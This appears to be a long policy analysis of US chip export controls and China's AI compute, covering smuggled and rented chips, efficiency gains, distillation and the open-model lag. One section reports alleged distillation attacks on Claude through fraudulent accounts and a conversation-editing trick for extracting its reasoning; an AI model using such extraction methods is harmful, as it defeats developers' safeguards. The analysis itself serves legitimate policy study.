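Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, two countries can record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may have contained chips that were legal to sell. Any smuggled chips in this gap may also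 appear in the Supermicro, Megaspeed or Singapore cases, so they can't simply be added to the 660,000.

### From a national total to a working cluster

To train a large model, a developer needs thousands of chips in one place, with fast connections between them. A country can therefore have hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips and still have few places to train such a model.

Much of the known trade is in smaller lots. Epoch AI cites press reports of dealers who sold dozens of chips a month, and of one who said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth $13.4 million in total. Such purchases add to China's total stock of chips but don't bring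 any developer much closer to a frontier model.

Some orders are larger, and a few are close to what V4-Pro needed. One broker arranged a $120 million sale of servers containing 2,400 H100s, and another handled 4,800 H100s worth $230 million. But the buyer of the 2,400 H100s was an electrical appliance maker, so those chips help DeepSeek only if DeepSeek can rent or buy them.

Some chips in a cluster of thousands will fail during a months-long training run. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia won't service smuggled clusters, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. The total also includes every chip smuggled since 2024, some of which must have worn out or become too slow to be worth using.

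Prices suggest that supply falls well short of demand. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. If the manufacturer's price for a new Blackwell is $70,000, the 2,100 chips that could train V4-Pro in two months would cost $220 million to $290 million when smuggled. The disputed documents about Moonshot's deal in Qingyang show an even higher premium for renting Blackwells inside China.

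Developers might eventually train one model across many small sites. This would make scattered chips more useful but wouldn't increase their number, as the Chip Briefing newsletter notes in *Weekly*.

None of this rules out a smuggled cluster the size of V4-Pro's. A developer needs only one, and a buyer who can spend more than $200 million can probably outbid appliance makers and universities. Assembling, connecting and repairing smuggled chips become more serious problems for a cluster 30 or 60 times as large.

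### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Cloud providers don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out and chips reserved for American AI developers. Chinese companies could in principle rent the rest. The lower figure is the total from deals that journalists had reported.

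King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure. ChinaTalk estimated slightly over 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, after allowing for unreported deals. That would make renting the largest source of computing power for Chinese companies, ahead of Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggling.

Some reported deals to rent chips abroad are much bigger than any known smuggled cluster. In March 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, although Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. Aolani would own and operate the machines, and Nvidia said the arrangement was legal, according to Tom's Hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent made a $1.2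 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s.

The delay in sending data between countries is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk cites it as one. The time-critical traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same data centre. The developer has to send the training data in once and take the finished weights out, and a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't affect either. A reader of the ChinaTalk article made the same point and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

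Chinese companies seem to train models on chips rented abroad. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese engineers travelled to Malaysia in March 2025 to build models on rented Nvidia servers and planned to take the models home. American developers also train on other companies' machines. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI.

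The estimates of rented computing power are still higher than what is available for training. ByteDance said it would use the Malaysian chips partly to serve customers outside China. The million or so H100-equivalents are also spread over many data centres and companies, and a developer like DeepSeek can't use a cluster that ByteDance has reserved.

### Smuggling or renting?

A Chinese developer that wants American chips faces different risks on each route.

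| | Smuggled chips in China | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| US law | Supplying them without a licence is illegal | Generally legal until 19 November 2026; larger deals now require the chip supplier to have a licence |
| Estimated total | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents |
| Large reported deals | 2,400 and 4,800 H100s | 15,000 and 36,000 Blackwells |
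| Maintenance | No help from Nvidia | The data centre's owner is responsible |
| If the US tightens its rules | Existing chips keep working, but new ones become scarcer | The provider may have to stop serving the customer |

Until November 2026, renting chips abroad was better than smuggling them in almost every respect. A developer could legally get newer chips in larger numbers, and could rent them for years at a time. According to the Carnegie Endowment, much of the computing power in South-East Asia will go to Chinese customers under contracts lasting five to seven years.

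The November rule reversed part of this advantage, because the United States can now refuse a licence for a large rented cluster but can't switch off a smuggled server in Inner Mongolia. The Malaysian cluster that ByteDance arranged to use is more than a hundred times the size at which a supplier now needs a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so ByteDance may be able to keep its chips, but a long contract no longer guarantees access.

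Companies that buy smuggled chips can rely on the ones they have, but not on getting more. The American and Singaporean prosecutions may have shut down some of the largest smuggling operations, and Epoch AI thinks they may have reduced smuggling. However, a crackdown on renting could increase it again. When the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. Companies that lose their rented chips in 2027 will have the same incentive to buy smuggled ones.

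### Enough for what?

The table compares what several training runs would need with the supplies of smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. It assumes that a developer uses H100s at 33 per cent utilisation, which DeepSeek achieved with V3, and that training takes two months for V4-Pro and three months for the larger models.

| Need | H100s | Share of low smuggling estimate (290,000) | Share of median smuggling estimate (660,000) | Share of ChinaTalk's rental estimate (1.03 million) |
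|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro's main run | 5,700 | 2% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek's research and training for a year | 4,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 3% | 0.6 to 1.5% | 0.4 to 1% |
| A run the size of Grok 4 | 194,000 | 67% | 29% | 19% |
| A run the size of GPT-6 Astra | 389,000 | 134% | 59% | 38% |
| OpenAI's research and training in 2024 | 190,000 to 380,000 | 66 to 131% | 29 to 58% | 18 to 37% |

Either smuggled or rented chips are enough for a training run the size of DeepSeek's. Even if the low smuggling estimate is correct and nine-tenths of those chips are too old, too scattered or in the wrong hands, the remaining 29,000 H100-equivalents could supply five clusters the size of V4-Pro's. If 36,000 rented Blackwells worked as efficiently as V3's smaller cluster, they could finish V4-Pro's main run in about four days.

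The other Chinese models with signs of Blackwell training needed similarly few chips. Unemployment Labs' best estimates are 500 to 600 Blackwells for MiniMax-M3 and 1,100 to 1,650 for Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. If both V4 models, Kimi K3, M3 and Ling had trained at the same time, they would have used between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, about 3 per cent of the median smuggling estimate. The developers may have rented some or all of these chips, but smuggling alone could have supplied them.

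Enforcement would therefore have to stop nearly all smuggling to prevent such runs. Stopping 90% of the smuggling through 2025 would still have left about 66,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than ten clusters like V4-Pro's, though a developer would probably have had to wait longer and pay more for its chips.

Grok 4, one of the largest closed models, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 50 times as much as V4-Pro. Training a model like it in three months would take 194,000 H100s or about 77,000 Blackwells. These chip counts are underestimates if Grok 4's total includes much reinforcement learning.

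By the median estimate, one developer would have to gather nearly a third of the smuggled chips in China in one data centre to carry out a frontier training run. All the chips in the Supermicro allegations would not be enough, and prosecutors say those went through a network of brokers. A cluster this large would also be hard to keep secret, because it would need about as much electricity as a small city.

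Renting could work if the developer had more time. ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells could match Grok 4's total training compute in six to seven months, or GPT-6 Astra's in a little over a year. There is no public sign that any Chinese company has attempted a run of this size. Kimi K3, the largest of the recent open models, used at most a twentieth of Grok 4's compute. ByteDance might have the money for a much bigger run, but it also needs chips to serve its users.

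If the leaders' training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a three-month frontier run a year from now will need nearly 2 million H100-equivalents. That is above the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips and of ChinaTalk's range for rented ones, though well below the 9 million that King calculates Chinese companies could in principle rent. To keep matching the largest runs, a developer needs a chip supply that grows about as fast as the leaders' supply, so a ban that only slows new deliveries can still keep it behind.

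Whether smuggled and rented chips could supply a laboratory for a whole year depends on the laboratory. A few large smuggled orders or one medium-sized rental contract would cover the 4,000 to 10,000 chips that DeepSeek may have needed.

OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, this would pay for 190,000 to 380,000 H100s running all year, and the company is much larger now. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is about equal to the total that xAI, the developer of Grok, had at the end of that year.

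Developers also need chips to serve users. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated that China's AI companies need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to train and run their models, almost exactly the supply it had found in its first article. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. If both are roughly right, all the smuggled and rented chips in ChinaTalk's count would meet only about half of OpenAI's needs, and China's developers have to share them.

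Renting chips abroad is more promising than smuggling them. Only renting could plausibly supply a Chinese lab on the scale of a leading American one, because a customer with enough money can order tens of thousands of new chips. But renting is also easier for the United States to restrict, because cloud providers depend on Nvidia for new chips.

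## How far can better methods and copying from stronger models replace chips?

A developer that can't get more chips can try to need fewer by training more efficiently, learning from a stronger model's answers, or starting from weights that someone else has published. Within a few years, these methods could let a developer reach a fixed level of ability with a few dozen chips, and possibly a handful. They are much less useful for reaching the frontier, because developers with more chips can use them too, and copying requires that someone else has already built a model to copy.

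### What DeepSeek's methods save

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. The saving at equal quality is smaller, because a dense model that large would probably be better. Sanderson and colleagues cite an earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model that matched a dense Llama 2 model with 40 per cent of the compute, and another team's mixture-of-experts model that trained about seven times as fast as a dense one.

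Low-precision arithmetic uses shorter numbers. A chip can typically multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and they take up half as much memory. But they introduce more rounding error, since an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. For V3, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and kept the rest in longer ones. For V4, it cut the experts' weights to 4 bits, and rounded them during post-training so that the model would adapt. This halves the memory those weights use again but doesn't speed up the arithmetic on today's chips, though *DeepSeek-V4* mentions a possible gain of a third on future hardware. Shorter numbers let the same chips finish a training run sooner, but they don't reduce its FLOP count.

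Compressed attention saves work on long texts. In the attention step, a model compares each token with the ones before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. V4 avoids most of this work by combining two kinds of attention layer. One merges the stored records of neighbouring tokens and compares each new token with only the most relevant merged records. The other merges many more tokens into each record and compares each new token with every merged record. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed, and 10 per cent of the memory for stored records.

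Those figures are for running the finished model. The main training run gained less, since DeepSeek began it with much shorter texts. Reinforcement learning probably gained more, because it involves generating many long answers.

### How fast does the compute for a fixed ability fall?

Epoch AI's older estimate, that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study that covered only main training runs. Its February 2026 article *The least understood driver of AI progress* covers all training and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Bengio and colleagues give a range of twofold to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a higher rate, but it considers only how much less compute later developers need to match an ability that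 already exists.

These rates lead to very different results after three years. The table starts from V4-Pro's main run, which took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2,000 Blackwell chips running for two months.

| Annual fall | Total fall over three years | Compute needed (FLOP) | Blackwell chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 250 for two months |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.6 × 10^23 | 75 for two months |
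| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 9.7 × 10^21 | 2 for two months |
| 50-fold | 125,000-fold | 7.8 × 10^19 | 1 for about a day |

A chip limit is difficult to enforce against a developer who needs 75 chips and hopeless against one who needs two. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly concludes that compute-based governance in general would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Even one year at the tenfold rate would cut the time needed to train a model as good as V4-Pro within BIS's rental limit from 14 months to about six weeks.

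The last two rows are much less certain than the first two. Researchers know the training compute of few models, and comparing a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless calculation would turn this into a yearly efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times. Developers can also tune their models to the benchmarks used to measure progress.

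If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have used its compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't differ enough to explain that. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to better training data, including text generated by other models. The tenfold rate therefore already includes some copying, and multiplying it by a separate saving for distillation would count that copying twice.

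Some of the measured improvement also depends on having a lot of compute. In small experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from such experiments to much larger runs and attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

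If that is right, a developer limited to a small compute budget gains efficiency more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency at a fixed 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months, compared with 8 months in the 2024 study. The extrapolation is very long, since the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and frontier runs are now hundreds of millions of times larger. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that two chips will be enough in three years.

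### Why developers with more chips stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better methods and cheaper hardware. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, so a small developer can match last year's best model. The "performance effect" lets each developer reach a higher level with the same spending, which a large developer can use to build a better model.

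In one model, if a dangerous ability appears only above a certain level of performance, the biggest spender reaches it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in one year, or in about two years if the cut is threefold. By then the leader will have advanced further, especially if it keeps buying chips and keeps its discoveries secret.

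However, when extra performance stops being useful, the leaders' advantage shrinks and others catch up. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth very little. The same may be true of some dangerous abilities, since an attacker whose model can already design a working pathogen may not care that another company has a better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defence, but they doubt this would work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

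A developer short of chips could keep up only by finding better methods faster than its richer rivals. A shortage does encourage efficiency, and DeepSeek has been inventive. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models. Ideas also spread in both directions, so American companies can use whatever DeepSeek publishes. Even a developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run.

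### Which methods work without many chips?

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether some methods help at any scale while others help only with a lot of compute. They trained small language models for 50,000 steps, adding one method at a time. They divided the number of steps the basic model needed to reach a given result by the number the modified model needed. A ratio of 2 means the method halves the compute needed.

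| Method | What it does | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the distance between words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | FlashAttention uses the chip's memory better | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored records within the attention step | 0.67 | 0.93 |
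| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some of the others | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first two methods helped even the smaller model. The last two made it worse but did almost no harm to the larger one, which suggests that they need scale. The team estimates from earlier papers that methods that depend on scale bring much bigger gains, 20-fold to 50-fold for the transformer and 7-fold to 11-fold for mixtures of experts. It concludes that chip controls can slow progress but not stop all of it.

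The experiments support that conclusion only weakly. The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and V4-Pro is about 15,000 times larger than the larger of the two. Modern models already use methods like the first two, so a developer can't gain from them again. The team also had too little computing power to test mixtures of experts.

Its classification is more useful for seeing what chip controls have failed to prevent. Sanderson and colleagues think mixtures of experts help most above about 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 with more than 30 times that much compute, so the controls left it with plenty to benefit from methods that need scale. A much tighter limit might have denied it the benefit of those methods as well as the chips.

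### What a stronger model's answers can teach

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for every possible next token. Users of a closed model usually see only its finished text, so people now also use the word for training on that text. A developer can use the stronger model to produce worked solutions, records of software tool use, or new problems for reinforcement learning, and to grade the attempts of the model being trained.

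Copying a stronger model can take little data. DeepSeek distilled R1, its reasoning model, into several of Alibaba's Qwen models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3. A small model can evidently copy a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge, since the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 83.9 per cent on the same test but only 33.8 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5.

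From this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The saving can be far greater for a narrow skill. This weakens a chip limit aimed at one dangerous ability, though a copier would need access to a model that has the ability and reveals it in its outputs. Developers of closed models try to block answers about making pathogens, for example. Hacking ability may be harder to protect from copying, because it relies on the same coding skills that paying customers want.

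Distillation is also poor at teaching long tasks. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains that a model trained this way learns from situations the stronger model encountered, but its own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar ones. If the model has an independent chance *ε* of going wrong at each of *T* steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*. When *ε* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent over ten steps and 63 per cent over a hundred. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recover from its own errors, but this training requires chips.

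Grading avoids part of this problem, because the stronger model judges what the weaker one did. Closed developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is the most valuable text to copy.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks the claims down by company.

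| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning; grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical data, in some cases to particular researchers. It also reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in the matter, but its claims are specific.

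In April, a White House memo on the issue accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale campaigns", and the State Department told its embassies to warn other governments. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek had earlier said that V3's data came from the web and that it had not deliberately used text generated by OpenAI's models.

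In July, White House adviser Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. China's Commerce Ministry then denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but said the practice was widespread in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the government nor Anthropic has measured how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

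### How much did copying contribute to Kimi K3?

Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers were used to train K3. Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes other experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". Some of them pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

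Xian's dates leave out the three days in June before Anthropic shut Fable 5 off. With those days included, the public had about 18 days of access before K3's launch. That is too short to have shaped much of a main training run lasting two to three months, but long enough for Moonshot to add some data in post-training. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models. Epoch AI borrows an assumption from AI researcher Nathan Lambert that each of the 3.4 million alleged exchanges had 10,000 tokens. At that length, Moonshot would have collected 34 billion tokens before Fable existed, eight times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

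If Anthropic's account is right, copying from Claude probably helped K3 with coding and tool use. But it can't explain the whole model, because Moonshot still had to carry out the main training run and build a large reinforcement learning system. The case against DeepSeek is weaker, since 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion tokens. DeepSeek may have copied more from other companies, and OpenAI has also accused it of copying.

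ByteDance's founder reportedly banned distillation of rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. ByteDance can do without distillation more easily than most, because it has far more chips than a company like Moonshot.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because copying at scale takes advanced chips. This argument holds for the reinforcement learning that usually accompanies distillation, but less so for training on the collected answers. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Training a model like V4-Pro on that many would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which about 60 Blackwell chips could do in a week.

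Restricting access to the models themselves would do more to prevent copying. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing past conversations to extract Claude's reasoning, as Zhou (2026) describes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. But every company with a strong model has to do the same. After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on copying, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. American companies could also keep their best models private, which would leave copiers further behind the frontier.

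### Starting from published weights

A developer that starts with another company's weights can skip the main training run. DeepSeek's costs give a sense of the savings, though it built R1 on its own V3. According to Taboga, the reinforcement learning for R1 cost about $294,000, compared with $5.6 million to train V3.

Distillation reduces the compute needed even further. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for one pass over R1's 4 billion tokens of distillation data takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute used to train V3. A single Blackwell chip could do it in 11 days. Distilling into larger models takes more hardware, but still far less than it took to create those models.

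American companies use this route too. Cursor, which makes coding software, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its Inkling model. Open weights are ideal for distillation because nobody can close the copier's account, and the copier can see the model's full output probabilities and reasoning.

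Published weights let a developer match the best open model from the start, but surpassing the best closed models would take improvements that the closed companies lack. The frontier hardly matters for a fixed dangerous ability, because once one company publishes a model with that ability, a chip limit no longer delays anyone who can run or modify the model.

The limit may even have to stop the publication of weaker models. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning training improved results on some mathematics and science tests by as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A model that was safely below the danger level when it was published could therefore rise above it after someone else adds a round of training that uses relatively little compute.

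## How much have chip controls delayed Chinese open models?

Chip controls have probably delayed Chinese open-weight models by months rather than years, but nobody can measure the delay directly. On 3 December 2026, the best of these models was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Some of each gap would probably exist even if Chinese developers could buy any chip they wanted.

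### From test scores to months

To express a gap in months, researchers take an open model's score and find the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high. If *O*(*t*) is the best open score on date *t* and *F*(*s*) is the best closed score on date *s*, then

lag on date *t* = *t* − (the earliest *s* for which *F*(*s*) ≥ *O*(*t*))

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Without a better open model before July 2027, it would reach ten months.

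Other measures give longer lags. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were an average of four months behind on Epoch AI's index of general ability. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

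These gaps are between open and closed models, but they are close to the gap between China and the United States, since the best open models are Chinese. Chinese developers also don't seem to have much better closed models. In April 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 152.

### One model, four lags

DeepSeek estimates from reasoning tests that V4 trails the frontier by three to six months. On those tests, V4-Pro beat two closed models from November and December 2025 and fell slightly short of two from February and March 2026. V4-Pro came out in late April, so its lag would be about two months by Raschka's method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same method with a different index and puts V4-Pro's lag at 2.2 months.

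Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much longer lags when it tested V4-Pro's hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours in total.

| What the test measures | Closest closed model | V4-Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|
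| General ability | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Reasoning, as DeepSeek judges it | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Long simulated attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Estimates of the lag probably differ partly because developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private tests may also measure different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

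A score also doesn't show how much computing the model used to get it. Taboga reports that Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete one set of tests, while the median model generated 63 million. A developer can raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer, and users then pay for the extra computing.

The true gap is longer than the public one because laboratories keep some models to themselves. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Barry's comparison includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April.

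Developers can also weaken a model on purpose. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. A hacking test would therefore show K3.1 Pro further behind for a reason unrelated to chips.

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. AISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, but cautions that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In its overall assessment of GLM-5.2's hacking, the US testing body CAISI calls the model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, without giving a figure in months.

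### What would Chinese developers have built with free access?

The gap has two parts:

observed lag = lag without controls + lag caused by controls

Researchers can measure how far Chinese open models lag the frontier, but not how much of that lag chip controls caused. For that, they would need to know what DeepSeek, Moonshot and others would have built if Nvidia could have sold them any chip. Researchers also have no earlier period to compare with, because the controls began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, names Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 as the first open model to approach the frontier.

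A lack of money would have held Chinese developers back even without controls. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they could not have bought as many chips. But the controls may be partly responsible for their low revenue. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked the chips to serve them.

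The controls may also have sped up the American leaders. When Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, a chip it doesn't sell to China goes to another buyer, often an American one. This widens the gap between American and Chinese models without slowing any Chinese developer. But a shortage also pushes Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which narrows the gap.

American developers who publish weights offer a rough comparison, since they can buy any chip they can afford. Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024. By the same measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. The Chinese models were about as far behind as the American ones, so a lag of a few months is not by itself a sign of a chip shortage.

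This doesn't show that the controls had no effect. The American companies with the best models mostly keep them private, so Ergo shows how good Amazon's published model is, not how good a Chinese model would have been with Amazon's chips. Five models are also too few to conclude much from.

### The record since 2022

Epoch AI's import data show that China has a large shortage of AI computing power. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. But that 10 per cent excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be their largest source of computing power.

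The size of Chinese training runs also suggests a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the leading Chinese open models from May 2025 to January 2026 each used between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If their developers had kept up with the leaders' fivefold annual growth, their runs would have nearly tripled in that time. Larger runs followed in 2026 with V4-Pro and K3, which both show signs of Blackwell chip use.

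But OpenAI, which faced no chip ban, also published an open-weight model in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers may have chosen this size partly because smaller models are cheaper to run.

The lag has not followed chip policy in any obvious way. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and shrinking to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. V3's H800s needed no export licence until October 2023, so the controls had barely affected the model with the longest lag. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, came out less than a month later and was 130 days behind on Raschka's index. A cheap round of reinforcement learning can evidently change the lag by several months.

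Other series show different trends. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months in an October 2025 study to four months in May 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The series disagree too much for anyone to credibly attribute a change of a month or two to a particular chip rule.

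### What the developers say

In 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by Sanderson and colleagues. Liang had little reason to advertise that American policy was working, which makes the remark more credible. But a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for a company that is behind, and the remark includes no estimate of how many months the bans delayed DeepSeek.

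The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive around July 2027 instead of January. If the interval stayed at twelve months, the model after K4 would be a year late.

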